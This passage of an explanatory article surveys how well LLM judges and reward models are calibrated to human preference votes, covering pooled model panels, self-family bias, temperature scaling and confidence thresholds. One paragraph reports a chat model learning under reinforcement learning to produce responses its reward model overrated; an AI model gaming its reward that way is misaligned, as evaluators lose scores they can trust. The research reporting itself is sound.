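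A high agreement rate can also hide poor detection of unusual pairs, because missing them lowers agreement very little if they are rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used language models to check BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. The models agreed with the majority of the remaining human judges more often than panels of five people did, but they detected few of the problem pairs, and none clearly matched more than one human judge at detecting them. BLiMP had only 19 such pairs, and the best model's shortfall against a three-person panel was within the margin of error. Judging grammar is also a different task from comparing chat responses.

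GPT-6 Luna, a recent model, did better in the comparison with human raters described earlier. People agreed with one another much more often where the judge was more confident, so it distinguished contested pairs from clear ones, at least for raters on one project. The failures of the Llama-based reward models in 2024 therefore may not apply to current judges.

### Majority labels and single scores

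Training on majority verdicts explains part of the overconfidence, because majorities are more one-sided than individual votes. Of the two versions trained for *Diverging Preferences*, the one trained on majority labels had higher average confidence on both datasets.

Hard labels don't have this effect when each comes from one person. Bai and colleagues also trained on recorded winners, but each winner was a single crowdworker's choice, and such choices average out to the vote share. They typically trained for one pass over the data, which may also have helped by giving the reward model less opportunity to memorise comparisons and become overconfident.

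Some datasets also exclude pairs with high disagreement. The standard release of HelpSteer2 does this, so a reward model trained on it gets few examples of what divides people. But this can't explain the results in the table above, because the researchers restored those pairs and the reward models still barely separated them from the clear ones.

A further possible cause is that a Bradley–Terry reward model has only one number for each response. The researchers tried replacing it with a normal distribution, whose mean μ represents the response's typical appeal and whose standard deviation σ represents how much people differ about it. The difference between two responses then has this distribution:

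r_B − r_A ~ Normal(μ_B − μ_A, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The correlation ρ allows for people who judge similar responses alike. A difference above 0.5 counts as a preference for B, a difference below −0.5 counts as a preference for A, and anything between is a tie. Suppose B's mean is one point higher and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the predicted split is 76% for B, 22% ties and 2% for A. If both are 2, the pair is contested despite the same one-point lead, with a predicted split of 57% for B, 13% ties and 30% for A.

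This version, trained on the full distribution of votes, identified contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and was as accurate as the ordinary reward models. Another version, which predicted the whole distribution of 1-to-5 ratings, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both are clearly better than chance, but would still rank a contested pair below a clear one in more than a third of comparisons. Predicting a distribution also wasn't enough by itself, since an older method that used means and variances but ignored ties and preference strength had an accuracy of only 53% on MultiPref.

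### Length and style

A judge that consistently favours a style on which people disagree will be overconfident on pairs that differ in that style. Length is the clearest candidate, since it was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. *STATe-of-Thoughts* computed quality scores for thousands of generated arguments from the verdicts of GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Argument length alone explained between 20% and 63% of the variation in those scores, depending on the topic, the judge and how the arguments were assembled.

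This doesn't prove that the judges were biased, because a longer argument may contain more good reasons. The reported human validation results don't show how strongly people's votes depended on length. A direct test would compare the judge's probabilities with human votes separately for pairs where the judge's preferred argument is much longer than the other, about the same length, or much shorter. If the judge were overconfident only when its preferred argument was much longer, length would be a likely cause.

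Judges also have consistent preferences about refusals. On contested MultiPref pairs where one response complied and the other refused, the judge in *Diverging Preferences* chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of their comparisons, while plain statements of inability to comply lost 71% of theirs. The study doesn't give the human vote shares for these groups, so the size of any calibration error is unknown.

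The researchers found the same pattern in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. In six others, one model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other response in five. A model that refuses or asks for clarification more often could therefore score low on requests where many people would approve of that behaviour.

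### Unfamiliar responses and different people

Reward models that are well calibrated on their training distribution can be poorly calibrated on other data. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. When accuracy is below 50%, any confidence in the favoured response is overconfidence, so the helpfulness models that followed the calibration curve closely would have been badly miscalibrated at predicting which response people found less harmful.

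The same reward models could also be confidently wrong about text from an unfamiliar source. On a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the main reward model was 86% accurate, compared with a reported human average of 75%. In each of its three most confident mistakes, one response admitted ignorance and the other gave a thorough but misleading answer. In the worst case, the model preferred a fluent explanation of the US presidential election that got some of the numbers wrong. Anthropic researchers had written that response by hand, whereas the training data contained only text generated by models.

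The annotators can change as well as the responses. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, so a reward model calibrated to one group's votes needs a separate test before anyone uses its probabilities to predict the other's.

Reinforcement learning also creates a distribution shift, because it changes the chat model to produce responses with higher scores. Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a reward model on each half, then used one to train a chat model and the other to check the results. The two gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores on average. The chat model had begun to produce responses that this particular reward model overrated, so a larger score difference no longer meant that correspondingly more people would prefer the response. Larger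 reward models were more robust to this, and the researchers also retrained theirs about once a week on comparisons of the latest chat models' responses.

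## Does pooling several model judges reproduce a human panel?

An evaluator can also show the same pair of responses to several models and count their votes. If 24 of 32 models choose response B, its vote share is 0.75, but this estimates a human panel's vote share much less accurately than 32 human votes would. On three tasks with 100 human votes per item, the vote share of 32 models was about as far from the human vote share as that of two to four randomly chosen people. A formula fitted to enough human labels can turn the models' votes into better probabilities.

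### How shared errors limit a panel

Pooling helps when the judges' errors cancel. Take a model's error on a pair to be its vote (1 for B, 0 for A) minus the human vote share for B. Suppose that the errors of K models average zero over many pairs, that each model's errors have variance σ², and that any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then

σ²/K + (1 − 1/K)ρσ²

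The first term shrinks towards zero as the number of judges grows, but the second approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.4, five judges reduce the variance to 52% of a single judge's and 32 judges reduce it to 42%, but adding more judges cannot bring it below 40%.

The mean of K independent judgements would have a variance of σ²/K, so a correlated panel of K judges has the same variance as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is its effective panel size. With a correlation of 0.4, 32 judges have an effective size of 2.4, and the limit for an infinite panel is 1/ρ, or 2.5.

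Models may share errors because they learned from similar text, but requiring each model to pick one option also produces shared errors. If 60% of people prefer B, every model that correctly identifies the majority's choice votes for B, which counts as 1 and overstates B's vote share by 0.4. Adding more such models leaves the panel's vote share for B at 1.

### Thirty-two models against 100 people

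*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measured how close a large panel of models comes to human vote shares. The panel had 32 models from ten developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model labelled 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI, the inference dataset with 100 human votes per item. About a third of the items had low human disagreement, a third medium and a third high. The models ran at temperature zero and returned only a label.

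The main result is an error-matched size, the number of independent human votes whose vote share would be as far from the human distribution as the model panel's is. With two options, let v be the human vote share and q the model panel's. As with any small panel, the vote share of m randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of v(1 − v)/m. Setting this equal to the panel's squared error, with both averaged over the items, gives

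error-matched size = average of v(1 − v) / average of (q − v)²

For three labels, the calculation adds up the squared gaps over the labels.

The 32 pooled models had an error-matched size of 2.30 on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.44 on αNLI, the task of choosing the event that better explains a story. On each task, four randomly chosen people would therefore be closer to the human distribution, on average, than the pooled models. On αNLI, the models' vote share typically differed from the human vote share by about 0.16.

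Adding more models of the same kind would barely help. Li, Yu and Li estimated ceilings of 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66 by assuming that new models would have the same average bias, variance and correlation as the existing ones. Doubling the panel to 64 would add at most 0.12 to the error-matched size.

The choice of models can matter more than their number. On MNLI, the five most accurate models had an error-matched size of 2.13. Replacing up to two of them could raise it to 2.55, above both the figure for all 32 models and the estimated ceiling. Across the tasks, the swaps that scored best on a related measure of diversity replaced models ranked in the top six for accuracy with models ranked 15th to 32nd. The weaker models helped because their errors overlapped less with the other models' errors. However, Li, Yu and Li chose and evaluated these panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller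 on new items.

Diverse errors don't always cancel, though. The panel looked equivalent to between 4.2 and 6.5 people on a measure of only how varied the models' errors were, but that measure ignores how large the errors are and whether they point in the same direction. A constant lean towards particular labels explained at most 11% of the panel's error. Most of the error varied from item to item, so shifting all the vote shares by a fixed amount wouldn't remove it.

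Models can choose the right labels and still have a low error-matched size. On αNLI, the majority verdict of the five most accurate models matched the human majority on 94% of items, but their vote share had an error-matched size of only 2.8 people. The four invented pairs used earlier, with vote shares of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, show how this happens. If all 32 models always chose the winner, the average squared error would be 0.085. The average v(1 − v) is 0.165, so the error-matched size would be 1.9 people.

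These tasks also involve inference labels, not preferences between responses. The error-matched size depends on how contested the items are, so the figures could be quite different for chat responses. The researchers' only check outside ChaosNLI used a different set of 32 models to label online comments as toxic or not. That set had an error-matched size of 1.5 when compared with 176,251 human votes on 1,000 comments, but toxicity labels aren't response preferences either.

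### Nine judges and two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, instead calculated effective votes from the correlation between models' mistakes. He marked each of nine models as right or wrong on each item, using the majority of the 100 human votes as the correct answer. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. Li, Yu and Li made the same calculation for their 32 models.

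| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-matched size, 32 models | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Estimated ceiling | 2.39 | 3.99 | 3.66 |
| Effective votes from correlated mistakes, 32 models | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Effective votes from correlated mistakes, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |

The larger and mostly newer panel had fewer effective votes than the nine-model panel. Its results imply an average correlation of 0.49 on MNLI, compared with 0.39 for the smaller panel. The larger panel included up to five models from the same developer, which may partly explain its higher correlation.

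Kohli also tested response pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that designates one response in each pair as better. The nine models had 1.99 effective votes there, so the result isn't limited to inference tasks. But the models were again compared against a single correct answer, and the experiment doesn't show how close the panel's vote share was to a human panel's.

Models often make the same mistakes, so their unanimous verdicts are less reliable than they look. On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they matched the human majority 91% of the time. Majority voting was right on 72% of all items, almost the same as the best single model. A simulation with independent mistakes predicted 94%.

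Using models from different developers did little to solve this. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes on MNLI fell to 1.93. Asking the models to reason first also made their mistakes more alike.

Some of this correlation comes from contested items rather than from flaws that the models share. People also depart from the majority more often on these items, so even independent human votes look correlated by this measure. Kohli estimated that ten randomly drawn human votes would count as only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, whereas ten independent human votes count as ten in the error-matched calculation.

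### The case for keeping weaker judges

A raw vote share gives every model equal weight, whereas a fitted combination learns each model's weight from items with known labels. If the models' mistakes are independent and a model is right with probability a, the ideal weight for its vote is log(a / (1 − a)). A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. A model that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, because its reversed vote is right 70% of the time.

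*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves that adding judges cannot worsen the best achievable Brier score or log loss, because a forecaster who knows exactly how the verdicts relate to the correct answer can ignore a useless judge. In practice, though, the evaluator has to estimate that relationship from labels.

Li tested this on four benchmarks of response pairs with designated correct answers, using between 38 and 174 judges. Li fitted the weights and a final correction to the probabilities on half of the pairs and tested on the other half. Before the correction, using all the judges was often worse than using only the most accurate ones. On JudgeBench, the log loss was 1.22 with all 38 judges and 0.50 with the best three. Always answering 0.5 would give 0.69. The weighted sum treats the judges as independent, so it counts shared evidence many times and produces probabilities that are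 far too extreme.

After the correction, the order reversed. The full panel had a lower log loss than the best three or the best five judges on all four benchmarks. It also beat the best ten on three of them, but the best ten did slightly better on LLMBar, a test of instruction following. On RewardBench 2, the log loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the best five.

However, the losses after correction are suspiciously low. The full panel's log loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench means that the combination typically gave the correct response a probability of 0.98, yet before the correction it picked the correct response on only 74% of pairs. Adjusting a single combined score is very unlikely to produce such an improvement if A and B are correct equally often. The correct response may always have had the same label in the data, in which case the correction could learn to give nearly the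 same output for every pair. The mathematical argument for keeping weaker judges doesn't depend on these figures, which are weak evidence of how much those judges help.

### When a larger panel needs more labels

The simplest way to fit a combination without assuming independence is to make a table that records, for each pattern of verdicts, how often B was the correct or preferred response. One such pattern is that models 1 to 5 choose B and models 6 and 7 choose A. Seven models that each choose A or B can produce 128 patterns, and an eighth model doubles the number. With 200 labelled pairs, many patterns would have one or two examples and some would have none.

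Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared such tables with simpler combinations with only a few parameters, such as a weighted sum of the votes. They used seven judges, mostly small open models, on four datasets with various numbers of labels. The simpler combinations had lower average squared error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11.

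The Arena100K dataset consists of real users' votes on pairs of chat responses, so it directly tests how well judges predict preferences. With 400 votes for fitting, a table of all seven judges had a Brier score of 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. Tables limited to fewer judges, 2.7 on average, scored 0.233. Adding judges made the probabilities worse because there were too few votes to fill the larger table. The simpler combinations scored 0.232. A calibrated judge that gave its preferred response a probability of 0.63 on every pair would score about the same, so even the best of these combinations predicted the votes only modestly better than chance.

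Besides the 400 votes, the researchers used another 200 to order the judges and 200 more to choose among the fitted combinations. An evaluator who tries many combinations needs enough votes for that final choice, or may pick one that scored well by chance.

A large table is worthwhile when the verdicts matter in combination and there are enough labels to learn the patterns. Zhu and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the answer depended on the combination of six judges' verdicts and could not be recovered by adding up their votes. With 16 labels, 77% of test cases had a pattern absent from the fitting data, and the table's squared error was 0.224. Once the labels covered all the patterns, the error fell to 0.061. The four real datasets showed little sign of such interactions.

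### Why the results are compatible

A raw vote share and a fitted combination are different estimators, even when they use the same verdicts. Suppose again that all 32 models choose the winner on each of the four invented pairs. The raw vote share is always 1 or 0 and has an error-matched size of 1.9 people. The models' unanimous choice gets 75% of human votes on average, so a formula fitted to those votes would output 0.75 or 0.25, the same calibrated probabilities as the invented judge Coarse. These probabilities have an error-matched size of 7.3 people, although the models are no more independent.

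Fitting can correct how we interpret a unanimous vote, but it can't distinguish between pairs that receive the same verdicts from the models, which requires judges that respond differently to those pairs.

Kohli's tests of better voting methods also fit this account. Methods that weighted the nine models by their estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, excluding one method that he set aside because its results were unstable. No positive weights can correct the verdict on an item when every model chooses the same wrong answer. But a fitted combination could still give unanimous verdicts on MNLI a probability of 0.91, the rate at which they were right, instead of the near certainty that nine independent judges would justify.

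### Models that favour their own family

A panel's vote share also depends on which models are in it. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied judges and responses from four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge compared responses from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements across all judges. No model judged its own responses, but judges did compare responses from other models in their family.

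A Qwen judge might favour Qwen's responses because it is biased or because they are better, so the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's responses. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses 62.0% support, and the other three judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference for Yi was also 7.6 points, even though its responses were the weakest overall. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have misleadingly suggested a 16-point bias for Qwen and almost none for Yi.

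Across the four families, the average difference was 6.7 points. If half of a panel came from one family, this would raise that family's vote share by about 3.4 points compared with a panel with no judges from that family. Changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families. Not all of these changes can be attributed to family bias, because replacing a judge can change verdicts for other reasons.

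Model judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because its wording is familiar. Such text was easier for them to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This correlation doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference.

To check whether the family effect reflected real differences in quality, Awuni and colleagues had three language processing researchers label 400 response pairs without knowing which models had written them. They excluded one annotator under criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs (kappa 0.48), and the model panel matched their shared verdict on 57% of these, compared with 42% for always giving the most common verdict. The family effect was just as strong after they accounted for the human verdicts. But the comparison leaves out the 134 pairs on which the two annotators disagreed, so it can't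 show how well the panel's vote share reflects divided opinion.

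## Can a small set of human votes correct a judge's probabilities?

A few hundred human votes are usually enough to correct a judge that is overconfident by a similar amount on all kinds of pairs, because the correction has only one or two parameters to fit. Correcting errors that depend on the kind of pair takes a formula with more parameters, and more votes to fit them. Evaluators can also use the votes to set a confidence threshold, accept the judge's verdicts above it and have people judge the other pairs.

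### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the judge's log-odds by a constant T, called the temperature:

corrected log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T

Suppose a judge gives its favourite a probability of 0.95 on many pairs, but people choose that response in only 75% of votes. The log-odds are ln(19) = 2.94 for 0.95 and ln(3) = 1.10 for 0.75, so the temperature has to be 2.94 / 1.10, or about 2.68. The same temperature then applies to all of the judge's other outputs:

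| Judge's probability | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After dividing the log-odds by 2.68 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards one half, and a temperature below 1 moves it away. Evaluators normally fit the temperature, T, to all the votes at once by choosing the value that gives the lowest log loss. This is the same logistic regression that measures the calibration slope, with the intercept fixed at zero, and T is 1 divided by the slope. So if there are enough votes to measure the slope accurately, there are enough to correct it. Evaluators still need to test the corrected probabilities on votes they didn't use to fit T.

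Blunt, the invented judge that always outputs 0.99 or 0.01, has a slope of 0.24 and needs a temperature of 4.18. Applying that temperature changes its outputs to 0.75 and 0.25, the same as Coarse's. Its expected calibration error (ECE) falls to 0, but it still gives clear and contested pairs the same confidence.

### Logistic and isotonic maps

Platt scaling multiplies the judge's log-odds by the slope β of the calibration regression and adds the intercept α. The intercept can remove a constant bias towards the first or second response. If the evaluator has already averaged the judge's outputs over both response orders, that bias is gone, and fitting an intercept only adds noise.

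Isotonic regression requires only that the corrected probability never falls as the judge's probability rises. Suppose people agree with the judge in 55% of votes where it outputs 0.7, 70% where it outputs 0.8 and 66% where it outputs 0.9, with 100 votes at each level. Agreement falls between the last two levels, so isotonic regression averages them and returns 0.68 for both. The method can correct a judge that is underconfident at 0.6 and overconfident at 0.9, which no single temperature can do. But each corrected probability depends on only some of the votes, so isotonic regression needs more votes than temperature scaling.

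*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 correction methods on ratings from 1 to 5, using four judges that included OpenAI's GPT-5. Fourteen of the methods significantly improved on the raw ratings, and they needed little data. Fitting methods to the whole labelled pool instead of a tenth of it reduced their average error by only 4.3%. After 200 labels, methods that update with each new label were typically within 5 to 6% of their own best result.

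Quantile matching, which ranked first, gives the judge's ratings the same overall distribution as the human ratings. Even a judge that rated responses at random could match that distribution perfectly, so a good match is not evidence of calibration. None of the study's measures tests whether a stated probability equals the frequency of votes.

### What a monotone map cannot repair

Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and Platt scaling with a positive slope are monotone maps, so they never reverse the order of two outputs. Suppose a judge gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 on a pair where 60% of people agree and 0.7 on a pair where 90% agree. Any monotone correction leaves the first probability at least as high as the second, so the best it can do is give both pairs 0.75. In the experiments by Subasic and colleagues, the median rank correlation between judge and human ratings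 was 0.494 both before and after correction.

A monotone map also can't correct opposite errors on pairs that the judge gives the same probability, such as the clear and contested pairs described earlier. An evaluator who knows the kind of request can fit a separate temperature for each kind, if each kind has enough votes.

### Eight judges and 55 chat models

Kargi and Salinas tested a one-number correction on public votes from Chatbot Arena. Eight open models each judged about 25,000 comparisons among 55 chat models. Each comparison had one visitor's vote. The judge graded both responses from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. The researchers averaged the six differences between the grades, repeated the process with the responses in the opposite order, and averaged the two results. They converted this score gap s into a preference probability σ(βs), where σ is the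 logistic function used earlier for rubric scores. With β = 0.5, a gap of one point gives a probability of 0.62 and a gap of four points gives 0.88. Larger gaps predicted people's votes better. When both the judge and the visitor chose a winner, they chose the same one 53% of the time at the smallest gaps and 85% of the time at gaps above four points.

The researchers held out one chat model at a time, as if it were new and had no human votes, and fitted β to votes on the others. They then estimated the held-out model's Elo rating from the judge's comparisons alone. The table shows the average error in these ratings, first with each verdict counted as a full win, tie or loss, then with calibrated probabilities.

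| Judge | Fitted β | Rating error, verdicts | Rating error, probabilities | ECE after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 63.4 | 17.1 | 0.040 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.54 | 55.9 | 15.7 | 0.058 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.38 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 0.051 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 47.4 | 14.4 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.60 | 46.0 | 13.6 | 0.102 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.41 | 43.9 | 24.5 | 0.055 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.46 | 34.5 | 19.8 | 0.031 |
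| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 27.5 | 16.7 | 0.027 |

Calibrated probabilities reduced the rating error for every judge. Seven of the eight judges had an ECE below 0.06 after fitting. With roughly a thousand votes in each bin, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.01, so most of the remaining error is real but small.

The ECE figures cover only single votes on comparisons where both the judge and the visitor chose a winner. The fitted probability is therefore the chance that a person chooses a response, given that the person doesn't declare a tie. Visitors declared a tie about 40% of the time. When the researchers counted each human tie as half a vote for each response, β fell to about 56% of its previous value. A four-point gap would then give a fitted value of about 0.75 instead of 0.88.

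The eighth judge, Qwen3.5-27B, had the worst ECE but the most accurate ratings. Its probabilities were about 10 percentage points too high in every bin, although fitting β should have removed such a uniform error. Kargi and Salinas report that it agreed with people 60.8% of the time in this analysis and 74.5% in another, so this error may partly reflect a difference in the comparisons used.

Better ratings are weak evidence that the probabilities distinguish one pair from another. In a separate experiment, the researchers ignored the size of the score gap and gave the winner of every decisive comparison a probability of 0.75. The average rating error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 when the probabilities were based on the gap. They chose 0.75 after seeing which constant worked best, but it is also close to the rate at which judges and visitors agreed on decisive comparisons. Most of the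 improvement in the ratings therefore came from no longer treating each verdict as certain, and even a judge like Coarse could achieve that.

The fitted β usually transferred well to other data. For five judges on a newer set of Chatbot Arena votes, the average rating error was 23.9 points with the original β and 23.0 with a refitted one. On ComparIA, a French-language site, the errors were 32.3 and 32.0.

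The two Qwen judges, which were not among these five, failed on the French data. Their agreement with people hardly rose with the score gap, and the fitted β fell to 0.13 and 0.14. Using probabilities still reduced their rating errors, but the rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.85 to 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.81 to 0.58 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B also reversed its choice of winner on 47% of comparisons when the order of the responses was swapped. Evaluators can detect this sensitivity to order without human votes, but they need votes to check whether agreement rises with the score gap.

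Fitting β separately for each language did not help much. For 10 of the 13 languages, it changed the rating error by no more than five points. For Czech, which had only 217 prompts, the fit followed noise and increased the error from 80.8 to 102.7 points. A separate correction for each kind of request is worthwhile only if the judge's errors differ between kinds and each kind has enough votes.

### Corrections that include response length

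If a judge overvalues long responses, the evaluator can add the difference in length to the regression. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, call their version of this model Bridge. It assumes that people's votes depend on a hidden preference score and that the judge's score is a stretched copy of it, shifted by features such as length:

judge's score = β × human score + γ × difference in length

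When the only possible verdicts are A and B, the judge's score is simply its log-odds. Rearranging the formula gives the corrected score:

human score = (judge's score − γ × difference in length) / β

Here β works like a temperature, so a value of 2 halves the judge's log-odds. Suppose that β is 2 and that every extra 100 words in response B raises the judge's log-odds for B by 0.5 beyond what human preferences justify. The corrected probabilities for B are then:

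| Judge's probability for B | B 200 words longer | Same length | B 200 words shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Unlike a monotone map, this correction can give different results for pairs with the same judge output, and it can reverse the verdict when the judge slightly favours a much longer response.

To fit Bridge, the evaluator obtains the judge's probability for each possible verdict, either from its token probabilities or by sampling several answers. They convert these probabilities into a score, then fit β, γ and the cut-offs between verdicts to the human labels. Two cut-offs allow for ties. The fit also gives a standard error for γ, so the evaluator can test whether length affects the judge and people differently.

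That comparison with people matters because some preference for length may be legitimate. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that if people also value a feature, removing its whole effect from the judge can widen the gap between the judge and people. They tested Bridge with six judges on Chatbot Arena and BiGGen Bench, a set of rated responses, and report that its predictions were more accurate and better calibrated than the judges' raw outputs. Predictions improved even when Bridge used no features such as length, so at least part of the gain came from rescaling. Bridge can correct only for features the evaluator includes, and only if their effects are roughly linear.

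### Position bias and very few human votes

A judge could be calibrated on average even if it leans towards the first response on some requests and the second on others. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that well-calibrated probabilities can't have position bias relative to people. This is true of a constant lean, which would show up as miscalibration, but not necessarily of one that varies between requests.

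Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, estimate a constant lean for each judge before using any human votes. Their method gives one score to each chat model, not to each response. The judge's log-odds of preferring model i to model j are

s_i − s_j + b if i's response comes first, and s_i − s_j − b if it comes second

where s_i and s_j are the models' scores and b is the judge's lean towards the first response. If a pair appears in both orders, averaging the two log-odds cancels b, as in the swap test, and half their difference gives b.

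The method can estimate b even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose the judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, always showing the first-named model first. If we add up the log-odds that the judge prefers the first model shown in each comparison, the models' scores cancel and leave 3b.

DIAL then combines the judges' corrected scores into a consensus and fits it to human votes. In its simplest form, it treats the human scores as a multiple of the consensus scores, so it fits only one number. Estimating 20 chat models' scores from votes alone requires fitting 19 numbers, because only differences between scores matter. With n votes, each fitted number adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss. With 200 votes, the total added loss is about 0.048 for the votes-only estimate and 0.0025 for the consensus.

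However, the consensus may be wrong in ways that rescaling can't correct, and more votes don't remove that error. If the error adds 0.01 to the log loss, the consensus is better than the human-only estimate only up to about 900 votes. Cai and colleagues therefore also developed an adaptive version, which uses the human votes to adjust the consensus itself and sets how much weight to give the judges.

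The researchers tested the method with 21 judges and more than 410,000 judgements on three benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, both the simple and adaptive versions closely matched the ranking from held-out human votes, even when they were fitted to few votes. The human-only method needed 800 votes before it gave finite scores in every trial. (A model that wins all its comparisons has no finite Bradley–Terry score.) When the researchers limited the judges to 2,000 comparisons, the simple version barely improved as human votes increased, while the adaptive version kept improving.

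These results concern rankings of chat models. The experiments on real votes measured log loss and rank correlation but not ECE. DIAL scores each model as a whole, so it makes the same prediction for every pair of responses from the same two models and can't identify which requests divide people.

### Simulated Annotators

Jung and colleagues designed their method for evaluators who want to know when they can safely accept a judge's verdict. They found that GPT-4-turbo was overconfident in both its stated confidence and its token probabilities, and that weaker judges were more overconfident. On AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B agreed with the human majority on 62% of pairs, with an ECE of 0.374. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 99%.

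An alternative, Simulated Annotators, uses a few examples of individual people's judgements. The evaluator writes one prompt for each of five annotators, containing five of that person's past judgements. The judge compares the new pair of responses under each prompt, and the evaluator averages its token probabilities for each response. The response with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

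The table gives the ECE for GPT-4-turbo, including two control versions with different labels in the prompts.

| Confidence measure | AlpacaEval | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.196 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.194 |
| Five prompts, random labels | 0.113 | 0.079 |
| Five prompts, majority labels | 0.106 | 0.062 |
| Five prompts, individual annotators' labels | 0.095 | 0.039 |

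Individual labels gave the lowest ECE, but random labels produced about 85% of the improvement on AlpacaEval and 75% on the summaries. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on imitating real people. Averaging over several prompts or including contradictory examples may have been enough to make the judge less certain.

### Setting a threshold for accepting verdicts

A better confidence measure still doesn't tell the evaluator where to set the threshold. Jung and colleagues set it with a sequence of statistical tests:

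1. Choose a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.
2. Collect human labels for a random sample of comparisons (500 in most of their experiments), and record the judge's verdict and confidence for each.
3. Begin with a threshold close to 1. Among the verdicts at or above it, count how many disagree with the human label.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. With a 10% chance of missing the target, this is the highest rate that would still produce so few disagreements at least 10% of the time.
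5. If the bound is no more than 10%, lower the threshold slightly and repeat the test. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.
6. For new pairs, accept verdicts at or above this threshold. Send the rest to a stronger judge or to people.

Suppose 12 of 200 accepted verdicts disagree with people, a rate of 6%. The upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. If 3 of 50 disagree, the rate is also 6%, but the bound is about 13% and the threshold fails. Even with no disagreements, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted verdicts to pass, so the first threshold can't be too strict.

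The procedure guarantees that, with at least 90% probability, the accepted verdicts will agree with people at least 90% of the time on average. The guarantee depends on the upper bound. Without it, when the researchers took the lowest threshold with 90% agreement in the labelled sample, GPT-4-turbo reached the target on new pairs of summaries in only 47.5% of runs, compared with 91% for the full procedure.

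A higher target leaves more pairs without a verdict. The table shows the percentage of pairs that received a verdict when the researchers used three judges in order of cost, passing a pair to the next judge if the previous one wasn't confident enough.

| Target agreement | TL;DR summaries | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 80% | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| 85% | 67.6% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 55.7% | 48.1% |
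| 95% | 28.9% | not tested |

GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with people on about 78% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. With a target of 80% agreement, the three-judge procedure gave verdicts on 79% of pairs, and 88% of those verdicts came from the two cheaper judges, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo.

People also disagreed more on the pairs without a verdict. Jung and colleagues collected three to five more votes per pair on Chatbot Arena pairs, and the majority's share averaged 90% on pairs with a verdict and 82% on the others. Panels this small overstate agreement. Even if people were evenly divided on a pair, the majority's share would average 69 to 75%, so 82% is compatible with considerable disagreement.

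### The assumptions behind the guarantees

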